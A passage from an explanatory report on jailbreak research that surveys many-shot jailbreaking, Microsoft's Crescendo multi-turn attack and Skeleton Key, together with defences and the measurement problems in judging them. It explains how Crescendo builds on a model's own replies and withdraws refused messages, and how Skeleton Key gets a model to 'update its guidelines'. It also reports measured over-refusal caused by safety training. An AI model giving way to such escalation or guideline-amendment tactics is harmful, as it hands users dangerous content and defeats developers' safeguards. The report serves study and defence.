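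After the fine-tuning, extra examples also no longer made a bad answer more likely on the insults or on either new source of harmful requests. On the remaining set they still did, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated from that trend that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They could not check this because their context window was 8,192 tokens. Many models accept far more than 32,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues tested Llama models on inputs four times that long.

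Fine-tuning had small side effects. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and was just as good at refusing harmful ones. It learned a new task from examples equally well, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only its style was clearly worse. When the judges compared replies from long, ordinary conversations, they preferred the original model. In one comparison, a judge chose the original's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, and the researchers thought that more varied conversations in the training data would correct this.

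Ackerman and Panickssery also rejected two other approaches. The first altered the model's internal activity to help it better distinguish its own words from the user's, but this either had no effect or disrupted harmless tasks too. The second trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies as well as the proper final answer. This flattened the curve very effectively, but they considered it too dangerous to pursue because the model might learn the bad behaviour in those replies.

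It is uncertain whether the study overturns Anthropic's finding. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to including attacks with made-up labels in the training data. Without these, the model did not generalise beyond what it had trained on. The two studies also used attacks of different lengths. Anthropic trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with as many as 49 harmful exchanges or 65 insults, and tested with no more than 48. They therefore did not test their model on attacks longer than those it had trained on, and it was on such attacks that Anthropic's training failed.

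The model's small size is another reason for caution, because Anthropic found that larger models generally learn faster from harmful examples. The study is good evidence that training can lower α in one small model without harming its ability to learn from ordinary examples. Developers of large models would need to repeat the study with attacks long enough to fill their models' context windows.

### Many-shot attacks on later models

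Later studies found the attack much less effective against commercial models than it had been against Claude 2.0. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reported that input classifiers easily blocked the plain version. A modified version got past the paper's classifier but never succeeded against GPT-4o.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, may have an additional advantage. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had not trained to resist many-shot attacks. With harmful requests, the attack succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, but in as many as 25% when the researchers reworded the requests.

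The clearest evidence that reasoning helps came from mathematics problems. The researchers told the model to ignore a marked section of the prompt, then filled that section with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every sum. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model spent more time reasoning.

Extra reasoning made no clear difference with the harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues thought this was because it was often unclear whether a general answer to one of these requests broke OpenAI's rules. The benefit also depends on the model doing the reasoning. When the researchers combined 64 examples with a prompt designed to make the model think less, o1-mini was much more vulnerable than o1-preview. They noted that developers could monitor for unusually brief reasoning.

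In 2026 Chen and colleagues published rates for four other large models, using a Meta classifier as the judge. The first two rates below come from HarmBench requests, and the other two apparently do as well. "No added defence" means that the researchers added none, but the companies may have been running their own filters.

| Model | Examples | ASR with no added defence (share of requests) | ASR with a refusal after the question |
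|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 | 10.7% | 2.1% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 12.1% | 2.5% or less |

The results with 256 examples are more informative. In Anthropic's HarmBench test, Claude 2.0 had complied with 31% of requests after only 128 examples. The comparison is rough because the judges were different, but it suggests that newer models learn less from harmful examples or start with more resistance. The results with 32 examples are harder to interpret because Claude 2.0 had also resisted most attacks of that length. Chen and colleagues also give inconsistent example counts for some of their rates, attributing Llama's 63.5% to 32 examples in one place and 64 in another.

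Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 still succeeded more often as the number of examples grew, so α had not reached zero. The tests also used only a small part of the largest context windows. At Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate of about 125 tokens per example, 256 examples take up 32,000 tokens, and a million-token window would hold about 8,000 examples. Kim and colleagues found that enough text, even if harmless, could weaken refusal, and they argue that developers need defences designed specifically for long inputs.

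Companies' models vary widely in their resistance to *involuntary in-context learning*, a related attack that needs only a few examples and presents the harmful request as a pattern to complete. *Cross Model Vulnerability to Involuntary In Context Learning Attacks IICL* (2026), which covered 100 model configurations, reports that the attack almost never worked on Anthropic's models but fully compromised Mistral's. Resistance can also fall between releases. Adversa AI, the security company behind the research, found that the attack failed completely on GPT-5 but succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.4.

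None of these studies gives a many-shot success rate for a model released in 2026. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This general finding about the most serious jailbreaks does not show how the model responds to a prompt containing hundreds of harmful examples.

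## How Crescendo leads a model on over several turns

On 2 April 2024, the day Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft posted a paper on an attack they named Crescendo. Both attacks use earlier text to make the model more likely to comply with the final request. That text is openly harmful in a many-shot prompt, but a Crescendo conversation starts with an ordinary question on a subject related to the attacker's goal. Each later message asks for slightly more, usually by referring to something in the model's last reply, until the model writes what it would have refused to write at the start.

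The researchers last revised the paper in February 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference that August. The results below come from the revised version, which covers some models released after April 2024.

### Small steps that build on the model's replies

The bookshop assistant from the first section must never reveal how a novel ends. A customer using Crescendo might first ask it how whodunits usually end, then ask it to relate its answer to the characters in one particular novel, and finally ask it to say more about the most likely possibility. None of these messages asks for the novel's ending, but the assistant may have given it away by the third reply.

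Phrases such as "your second point" or "that idea" let the user request something without naming it. The specifics are in the model's replies, so a filter that reads only the user's messages has little to flag. If the model refuses, the user can edit the last message and resubmit it, which removes the refusal from the conversation. The user needs no access to the model's internals and no unusual characters or role play.

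Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. They attribute the attack's success to a model's tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text it wrote.

### The profanity experiment

To test this explanation, the researchers analyzed a short Crescendo conversation with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that is free to download, so they could see the probability of each possible next word. The goal was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. Over three turns, they asked for a short history of English profanity, then a short history of the word, and then a paragraph using "it".

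Llama 2 nearly always began a refusal with "I" and an agreement with "Sure", so the researchers measured refusal and compliance by the probabilities of those two opening words. The percentages are therefore the model's probabilities for the first word of a single reply, not success rates over many attempts.

| Questions in the conversation | Compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
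| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| First, second, then third | 99.9% |
| First, second, then a version of the third that names the word | Under 1% |

Without the opening question, which contained nothing objectionable, the model would probably have refused the second. Even if it had answered the second, it would probably have refused the third.

In the last row, the model almost certainly refused when the request named the word, even though the meaning and the history were the same. This suggests that the earlier conversation had not simply overridden the model's safety training. Both the history and the indirect wording were necessary. The result fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization, because Llama 2 had apparently learned to refuse requests that mention objectionable content but not requests that refer to it only indirectly.

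Russinovich and colleagues then tested how much of the model's own text the attack needed. They cut its reply to the second question down to one sentence, restored the rest sentence by sentence, and measured the probability of compliance with the third question each time. Compliance became more likely as the reply grew, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but when they deleted it, the probability still rose to 100%. Deleting other influential sentences gave similar results, so no single sentence was responsible.

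In a simpler test, the Crescendo researchers gave the model a friendly line of dialogue and added increasingly angry context, and the model became more likely to continue with a swear word. This shows how context changes what a model is likely to write, but any text predictor would behave this way, and the test did not involve a refusal.

All of this evidence comes from one model and one mild kind of forbidden content. The experiment explains how a three-question conversation about swearing succeeded. It makes the same explanation plausible for more dangerous subjects, but it did not test them.

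### Whether the model's own words matter

In a later Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama 3 8B and a version hardened against single-message jailbreaks. They trained classifiers to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the models' internal activity. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on ordinary single-message examples.

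The researchers then applied the classifiers to the final, harmful answer from each of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping the answer the same but varying how much of the preceding conversation the model could read. When the answer followed a direct request, the models represented much of it as harmful. The share represented as harmful fell as the researchers included more of the Crescendo conversation, usually dropping sharply once they included one earlier exchange. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message contains enough harmful context to move the model out of the state in which it answers ordinary questions, and that it is still in that state when it writes the final answer.

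The researchers also tested the claim that models give special weight to their own text. They pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's. The internal measurements were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. When the final answer was prevented from drawing on the earlier replies, the model represented it as more harmful in some conversations. This changed little in others, where the user's questions seemed to matter more.

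The model's replies therefore provide useful context, but who wrote them apparently did not matter in these models. Having the model write them still helps an attacker, who would otherwise have to supply the material. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content could succeed or fail depending on whether it arrived in one message or several, so the result may not hold for every model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifiers may have detected some difference other than harmfulness between the conversations and the classifiers' training examples.

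### Tests by hand

Russinovich and colleagues first carried out the attack themselves on ten tasks, ranging from a story about a stabbing to instructions for making an illegal drug. They tested it on ChatGPT with GPT-4, two versions of Google's Gemini, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, with up to four attempts at each task.

They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, failing only with the drug recipe on Gemini Ultra. In two of the successes, both on Gemini Pro, the model complied but a filter on its output blocked the answer. The researchers confirmed this by repeating the attack through Google's API without the filter. The attack therefore got past the complete product in 67 cases.

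The result shows that skilled people could defeat the safety training of all the main models of the time, though the researchers themselves decided what counted as success. Several of the tasks, such as writing a blog post calling climate change a hoax, were also much less dangerous than the drug recipe.

### The automated version and its two success rates

The team built a tool called Crescendomation to run the attack at scale. GPT-4 plays the attacker, reading each reply from the target model and writing the next message. If the target refuses, GPT-4 withdraws the message and tries another. A run lasts up to ten rounds and counts as a success if separate GPT-4 judges decide that at least one reply accomplishes the task.

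The main test used 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, with ten independent runs for each. Russinovich and colleagues report both the average attack success rate over all runs and the share of requests on which at least one of the ten runs succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
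| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

On GPT-4, an average of 56.2% means that 281 of the 500 runs succeeded. Those successes covered 49 of the 50 requests, which gives 98%. The second number is higher because a request needs only one success in ten. If a request has a probability *p* of succeeding in each independent run, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

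**1 − (1 − p)^10**

The result is 89% when *p* is 20% and 99.97% when *p* is 56.2%. A score of 98% could therefore come from requests that usually failed or from requests that always worked.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much repetition alone can raise such a score. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, asking each one 50 times with the model set to vary its answers widely. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests, though this was easier because some were not really harmful. An at-least-once score therefore needs a comparison with plain requests repeated equally often, which the test on the 50 AdvBench requests lacked.

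The relevant success rate depends on whether the attacker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. An attacker with that ability can keep trying until a good answer appears, so the at-least-once rate is relevant. Someone without it needs the attack to work reliably, so the average is a better guide.

### How well the comparison holds up

According to the paper's abstract, Crescendo outperformed the other attacks on GPT-4 by 29–61%. Those percentages are Crescendo's lead as a share of its own success rate. In percentage points, it led by 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and by 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

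Part of Crescendo's lead may come from how the researchers ran the other attacks. Anthropic had not published code or examples for many-shot jailbreaking, so Russinovich and colleagues wrote their own version. The public model they tried first would not generate usable harmful examples, so they took 100 from an existing dataset, about as many as GPT-4 could take in. Since many-shot attacks improve with length and with well-matched examples, this version was probably weaker than it could have been. Chain of Attack's two scores are identical because the researchers ran it once per request with its default settings, so it could not benefit from ten separate runs.

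Crescendo also led in a second test, on 100 requests from HarmBench. Its average success rate on GPT-4 was 63.2%, against 38.9% for the same many-shot version. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the requests, compared with 70% for the many-shot version. The researchers later succeeded on the remaining nine by hand.

The judges make errors in both directions. GPT-4 sometimes marked a reply as a failure because it broke safety rules, even after classifying it as having done what the attacker wanted. Russinovich and colleagues added a second GPT-4 judge to catch these errors. This reduced them but occasionally introduced new ones. They also reviewed the highest-scoring replies by hand.

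Newer automatic judges still often miss successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues' three-model judging system agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 responses, but missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. False successes can be even more common. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437. The study did not test Crescendo or use GPT-4 as a judge, so its error rate does not carry over directly, but it does show the danger of counting an attack as successful if any single run succeeds. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of failed runs, an attack that never worked would still appear to succeed at least once in ten runs on 18% of requests.

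Using the same judge for every attack does not solve the problem, because a judge may make more mistakes on one attack's output than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as:

**reported ASR = T × a + F × (1 − a)**

Here *a* is the true success rate, *T* is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly and *F* is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of errors differs. The same can happen when two attacks are compared. That 14-point gap is close to Crescendo's 16-point lead over PAIR on GPT-4, but well short of its 40-point lead on Gemini Pro.

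*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from an independent comparison of five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. It first tested each attack with its original settings and judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges per request. It then limited every attack to ten exchanges and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

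| Attack | Original settings and judge | Equal limits, three judges agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo went from fourth place to first. It was also the strongest attack on two Llama models, while X-Teaming, which uses several AI agents to plan and revise the conversation, did better on GPT-5. Chain of Attack scored 22% in Microsoft's test on GPT-4 and 92.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test on GPT-4o, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not test many-shot jailbreaking, so the evidence that Crescendo outperforms it depends on Microsoft's version of that method.

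The researchers also swapped parts between attacks to see which parts mattered. Crescendo succeeded much less often when it used another attack's method of writing messages. The two strongest attacks based each message on the model's previous reply, while the other three used messages planned in advance. These results support the idea that Crescendo works by building on what the model has just written.

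### Whether a procedure can be universal

Earlier research had a stricter idea of a universal jailbreak. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a search for one string of characters that an attacker could attach to any request. Crescendo has no fixed text because its messages depend on the goal and the model's replies, so two successful conversations may have no sentence in common.

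Sharma and colleagues' definition allows for this because it covers any "(potentially automated) prompting approach", which includes Crescendomation. Crescendomation gives GPT-4 one general explanation of the method, with examples, and GPT-4 works out a new conversation for each request. The user changes only the request, as they would with a fixed prompt. The reusable text is in the attacking model's instructions instead of the message that the target receives.

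Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the instructions need little variety. The researchers compared Crescendo's single strategy, reworded at random for each run, with X-Teaming's list of separately planned strategies. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and the two methods eventually did about equally well.

To test whether individual conversations could be reused, Russinovich and colleagues took the attacker's messages from successful attacks on other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The messages worked for most of the 15 tasks, but less well than messages written for the target. A blog post about a politician's mental decline succeeded at least 90% of the time on both models, while an extremist manifesto and an explicit sex scene almost never did. Some of the copied messages referred to replies that the new model had never given, so the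 researchers regard these results as a minimum. The procedure transferred better than the individual conversations. In a separate test on 12 requests, Crescendomation succeeded at least 20% of the time with each request on every model, including Claude 3 and Llama 2 70B.

Crescendo is therefore universal as a method, but Microsoft judged only whether a reply accomplished the task, not whether it was as detailed as Anthropic's 2025 standard requires. The automated version also never got Llama 2 70B to write the manifesto or the sex scene, although the researchers managed both by hand.

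### Why the researchers expected it to last

Russinovich and colleagues expected Crescendo to be harder to stop than earlier jailbreaks, even after they published it, because its messages look like ordinary questions and change every time. A filter that matched the messages in their paper would miss differently worded ones, and blocking every similar question would stop students and journalists from asking about drugs, extremism or war.

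The researchers also saw a gap in safety training and testing. The benchmarks of the time used single messages because these are easy to write in advance and reuse. A realistic multi-turn test is harder to prepare, since each message depends on the model's previous reply. The researchers proposed using Crescendomation to generate conversations for testing and training, and Microsoft released it in PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems. The release gave attackers a working tool, although the researchers had notified OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft three months before publishing.

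Their prediction applied mainly to safeguards that examine the user's messages one at a time. Crescendo can disguise the request, but the final answer still has to contain the harmful content, which allowed Google's output filter to catch two of the manual attacks. In the USENIX article *Crescendo* (2025), Russinovich and Salem wrote that output filters were the only defence they knew of against multi-turn jailbreaks. These filters can still miss harmful answers, because misinformation can read like ordinary argument and simple character substitutions can disguise words that a filter would otherwise catch.

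## Defences that read the whole conversation

Before Crescendo, Microsoft's standard input filter looked for harmful intent in the user's latest message. In an April 2024 post about the attack, Microsoft explained that this failed because no single message was a threat by itself, keywords could not identify this kind of harm, and the pattern became clear only across several messages.

In the bookshop assistant example, the customer's last message asks the assistant to say more about the most likely possibility. If a filter receives only that message, nothing in it would justify blocking it. A filter that also receives the two earlier questions and the assistant's replies has enough information to flag an attempt to learn how one particular novel ends.

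### Microsoft's changes of April 2024

Microsoft's simplest change was to give its filters the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. The company found that this significantly reduced Crescendo's effectiveness, even without improvements to its existing detectors. The detectors could apparently already recognise an attacker's intent, but had been receiving too little of the conversation. This kind of fix needs no retraining, so a company can introduce it quickly.

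Microsoft also described AI Watchdog, a separate monitoring system trained on examples of attacks. SC Magazine reported that it checks both the user's messages and the model's answers. Microsoft kept it separate so that malicious instructions to the chat model would not influence it. Crescendo contains few such instructions, so checking the model's answers is probably more useful against it. Microsoft gave Azure AI Content Safety, its content-screening service, as an example of the approach.

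Third, Microsoft made software updates to the technology behind its AI products, including its Copilot assistants. It did not say what the updates contained or whether every product received both the wider filter and the watchdog.

Microsoft published no before-and-after figures for these changes, so "significantly" could mean that Crescendo almost stopped working or that it still succeeded in a large minority of attempts. The same post does give figures for Spotlighting, a defence against instructions hidden in documents, which cut the success rate of those attacks from more than 20% to below what Microsoft could detect. Microsoft also did not report how many harmless conversations the wider filter blocked. A student who asks about an extremist movement's history, then its arguments, then its propaganda may follow much the same path as an attacker.

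A filter that reads the whole conversation is aimed at the attack's mechanism, because it does not depend on the wording that the researchers published. But the classifiers in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study became less likely to flag a harmful answer as the conversation before it grew. Those classifiers examined a model's internal activity, while Microsoft's filters read the conversation itself, so the two results are compatible. A developer should still test a detector on long conversations before relying on it for them.

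Microsoft's filter may also miss evidence if it does not receive the messages that an attacker withdraws after a refusal. Russinovich and colleagues measured how much withdrawing messages helped their automated tool against GPT-4. The tool produced the article about a politician's mental decline every time without withdrawing anything, but it had difficulty producing the extremist manifesto unless it could withdraw refused messages. A filter that kept the withdrawn messages would have a record of repeated attempts at the same goal. Microsoft does not say in its post whether its filter keeps them.

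### What the other developers received

Russinovich and colleagues warned five organisations, including Microsoft, and sent them examples of successful conversations, the automated attack tool and an offer of help. They confirmed that each had received the report, in some cases by contacting several people at the same company. None of the organisations complained or asked for more time during the three months before publication.

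One organisation worked with the researchers to improve its filters, using the gaps that Crescendo had exposed. The paper does not name the organisation, which may have been Microsoft. Microsoft's post says only that the other developers knew about the attack and were protecting their platforms in their own ways. Neither document describes what those developers changed.

### Reminders attached to every message

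Russinovich and colleagues also tested two defences that other researchers had designed for single-message jailbreaks. Both wrap each user message in extra text that tells the model to put safety first. *Self-reminder* ends with an instruction to check that the answer is accurate, respects privacy and does no harm. *Goal prioritization* makes the model write out its thoughts before it answers, so that it explicitly weighs safety against helpfulness.

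The researchers ran their automated attack on GPT-4 with each defence in place, using 15 tasks and ten attempts at each. Both defences reduced the success rate on some of the harder tasks, such as a recipe for a toxin and an explicit sex scene. They made little difference to the articles on climate change and a politician's health, or to the story about a stabbing. The attack improved when the researchers raised the limits on rounds and withdrawn messages from 10 to 20. With the higher limits, it obtained a drug recipe despite the self-reminder. The researchers could not test 30 rounds because goal prioritization generated more text than GPT-4's context window could hold.

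Similar warnings had worked far better in Anthropic's many-shot experiment, probably because a many-shot prompt ends with an openly harmful question, which a warned model can recognise and refuse. A Crescendo message may be only a request to make the last answer more persuasive, which looks mostly harmless if the model considers it alone. This would also explain why the reminders helped least against misinformation, since even a finished piece of misinformation looks much like ordinary argument.

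### Were output filters the only defence?

Russinovich and Salem said in July 2025 that they knew of no defence except output filters. Taken literally, this was too strong, because Microsoft had already reported that its wider input filter helped, and other researchers had begun to publish defences designed for conversations. Zhang and colleagues mention two from 2025 that use the dialogue's history. One tracks how risk accumulates from turn to turn, and the other tries to stop a conversation before it becomes unsafe.

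The statement is easier to defend if it means that nothing else was dependable. Zhang and colleagues note that well-known filters such as Llama Guard and WildGuard classified each question and answer separately. In June 2026, *THRD* (2026) also reported that most defences that require no retraining still analysed one turn at a time.

A method called *circuit breakers* worked much better against single-message attacks than against Crescendo, which spreads an attack over several messages. The method fine-tunes a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal activity and the answer breaks down. Its inventors reduced the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then made 20 automated Crescendo attempts at each of ten harmful goals, and succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers.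 Their automatic judge did not always agree with their own definition of success, but it is unlikely to have been wrong often enough for the true rate with circuit breakers to be as low as 3.8%.

### Training on attack conversations

Circuit breakers had failed partly because their training data contained only single messages. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added multi-turn attacks to the training data for circuit breakers and three other methods, and also proposed their own method. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. PHTest, like XSTest, measures over-refusal.

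| Training method | Crescendo ASR (share of attempts) | Refused on XSTest | Refused on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 34% | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 8% | 27.2% | 57.3% |
| Preference training | 14% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
| Unlearning | 12% | 10.8% | 35.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 23.6% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 10% | 8.4% | 28.7% |

Preference training teaches the model to favour a refusal over a harmful answer. Unlearning trains the model to make harmful text less likely. When training included multi-turn examples, every method, including circuit breakers, greatly reduced Crescendo's success rate. The Crescendo rates are all even percentages, which suggests that each is based on about 50 attempts, so the trained models differ by only a few attempts.

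The differences in over-refusal are much larger. Fine-tuning on refusals gave the lowest attack rate, but the model then rejected more than half of the harmless requests in PHTest. Its score on a coding test also fell from 59.2% to 54.3%. Lu and colleagues argue that a low attack rate means little in a case like this, because the model may be refusing indiscriminately.

The X-Boundary paper traces the extra refusals caused by safety training to questions that are harmless but close to a dangerous subject, such as how methamphetamine damages the body. Inside the model, the representations of these questions lay near those of harmful ones, so training that suppressed the harmful representations also damaged the harmless ones. X-Boundary adds a training objective that pushes the two groups apart while it suppresses the harmful one. This removed nearly all of the extra refusals on XSTest, but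 on PHTest the trained model still refused twice as many harmless requests as the original.

The protection a model gains from safety training also depends on where the training conversations come from. *X-Teaming* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on two collections of multi-turn safety data: XGuard-Train, which its researchers built with their own attack, and SafeMTData, which the inventors of ActorAttack released, according to *TRACE* (2026). The X-Teaming attack succeeded 80.5% of the time against a model trained on neither collection, 49.1% after training on SafeMTData and 22.6% after training on XGuard-Train. ActorAttack succeeded 8.9% of the time after training on SafeMTData and about 19% after training on XGuard-Train. Each collection protected better than the other against its own creators' attack. Training on one kind of multi-turn attack therefore helps against others,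 but less than training on data from those attacks' own creators.

### Making the model decide first

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to make an explicit safety decision at every turn. The model writes a short assessment of what the user really wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then its reply. The researchers put the decision first because they reasoned that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and that a multi-turn attacker wins by making a helpful opening seem natural.

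The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmless conversations and conversations from five kinds of attack, including Crescendo. They rewarded only the last turn, because that is where the harmful request comes in an attack. When they spread the reward over all the turns, the model became too compliant, since most turns in an attack are harmless. In one version, the reward depended on whether the label matched the known nature of the conversation. In the other, a separate classifier judged the reply.

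The next table shows the percentage of attacks that received a response an AI judge considered safe (higher is better) and the percentage of harmless requests refused. The average covers five collections of attacks, including MHJ, whose attacks were written by people. XSB is another test of over-refusal.

| Model and reward | Safe, average | Safe, MHJ | Refused on XSTest | Refused on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
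| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, label | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama, classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, label | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen, classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The improvement is large, and the decision label seems to be responsible for much of it. When the researchers removed only the label, the model did worse on the human-written attacks than it had with no defence at all. Removing only the assessment did much less damage, though the model refused more harmless requests.

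Refusals on XSTest at least doubled in every version, and three of the four versions refused half or more of the harmless requests in XSB, so Ma and colleagues are generous in calling the loss of helpfulness modest. The human-written attacks still produced an unsafe answer between a quarter and two-fifths of the time.

The same study retested X-Boundary, training it on the new data. With it, 86.3% of Llama's responses were safe, but only 64.6% of Qwen's. Against the human-written attacks, it raised Qwen's safe responses only from 22.3% to 27.4%. Rival researchers ran these tests and may not have found the best settings for X-Boundary, but a developer could not assume that a method that worked on one model would work equally well on another.

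All these results may overstate how well the defences work, because Ma and colleagues replayed scripted conversations. They acknowledge that they did not test against an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, as a real Crescendo attacker would.

No one has found a way to avoid the trade-off between resisting attacks and over-refusal altogether. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, notes that training on attack conversations usually requires carefully mixing in helpful ones. When Ma and colleagues increased the share of attacks in the training data, the model resisted human attackers better but refused many more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Adding more harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly.

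These experiments used small, freely downloadable models, and large developers disclose less about their own training. OpenAI has built an automated attacker that can steer a conversation over several turns, but *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker has so far had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content.

### Crescendo against GPT-4o and GPT-5

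The best evidence of progress in a commercial model comes from MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. Counting only attacks that all three judges agreed had worked, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests (about 107) with GPT-4o but only 18.3% (about 29) with GPT-5. The limits and judges were the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference.

The other four attacks also did worse against GPT-5, with success rates 45% to 75% lower than against GPT-4o. This suggests OpenAI did more than train the model to recognise Crescendo. Allowing up to 50 exchanges raised Crescendo's success rate on GPT-5 only slightly, to 19.0%, but raised X-Teaming's from 25.2% to 37.7%. GPT-5 therefore still had a substantial weakness to persistent multi-turn attacks.

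The attacker in these tests was also fairly weak. Qwen2.5 32B, a freely downloadable model from 2024, wrote the messages, and each conversation had at most five turns. Microsoft's original tests used GPT-4 as the attacker and allowed ten turns. A stronger attacker with longer conversations might have done better against GPT-5.

The comparison cannot show why GPT-5 did better. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests of a commercial model measure the whole system, which for GPT-5 may include safety classifiers and monitoring of the model's reasoning. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5 also reasons before it answers. OpenAI may have trained the model on multi-turn attacks, screened its answers, begun to read whole conversations or done all of these. The researchers also did not measure over-refusal, so GPT-5 may have done better partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

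Another test covered newer models from all four outside developers that Microsoft's researchers had warned before publication. It allowed 20 exchanges and used one judge, so its rates are higher than those above.

| Developer | Model | Crescendo ASR (share of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 25.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 78.6% |
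| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.5% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 64.8% |

All four companies had received the same warning and the same attack tool by early 2024, yet Crescendo still worked on most requests with the Google and Meta models. Anyone can download Meta's models and run them without a filter, so only protections built into the model are certain to be present. Google, by contrast, controls access to Gemini and could screen every conversation. Zhang and colleagues did not test Copilot, which Microsoft said it had updated.

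## Skeleton Key and the separation of user from system instructions

On 26 June 2024, twelve weeks after the Crescendo paper appeared, Microsoft disclosed a jailbreak that does not hide what the user wants. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a user who asks the model to keep its safety rules but add a new one, which is to answer requests it would otherwise refuse and begin those answers with a warning. If the model agrees, it confirms that it has updated its guidelines, and the user can then ask directly for anything. Microsoft chose the name because the technique bypassed a model's safeguards completely.

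### Why one change opened every subject

The bookshop assistant from the first section is instructed never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer using Skeleton Key might suggest that it protect readers by writing "spoiler warning" above any ending it reveals. If the assistant accepts, it no longer has a reason to withhold any book's ending, even though the warning sounds like an extra precaution.

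The amended rule covers harmful requests in general, so the user does not have to persuade the model again when the subject changes. Microsoft says a model in this state can no longer tell malicious requests from others. But the models in its tests put the agreed warning on their harmful answers, so they may still have recognised the harm and changed only how they responded to it.

Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives fits the technique well, because promising a warning makes obeying the user seem compatible with being safe. In Microsoft's example, the user also described the people involved as trained and the purpose as research, which gave the model a reason to agree. Once the model agrees, its agreement stays in the conversation, and a later refusal would contradict it. Microsoft did not test how much each of these factors contributes, so this explanation has less evidence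 than the one for Crescendo.
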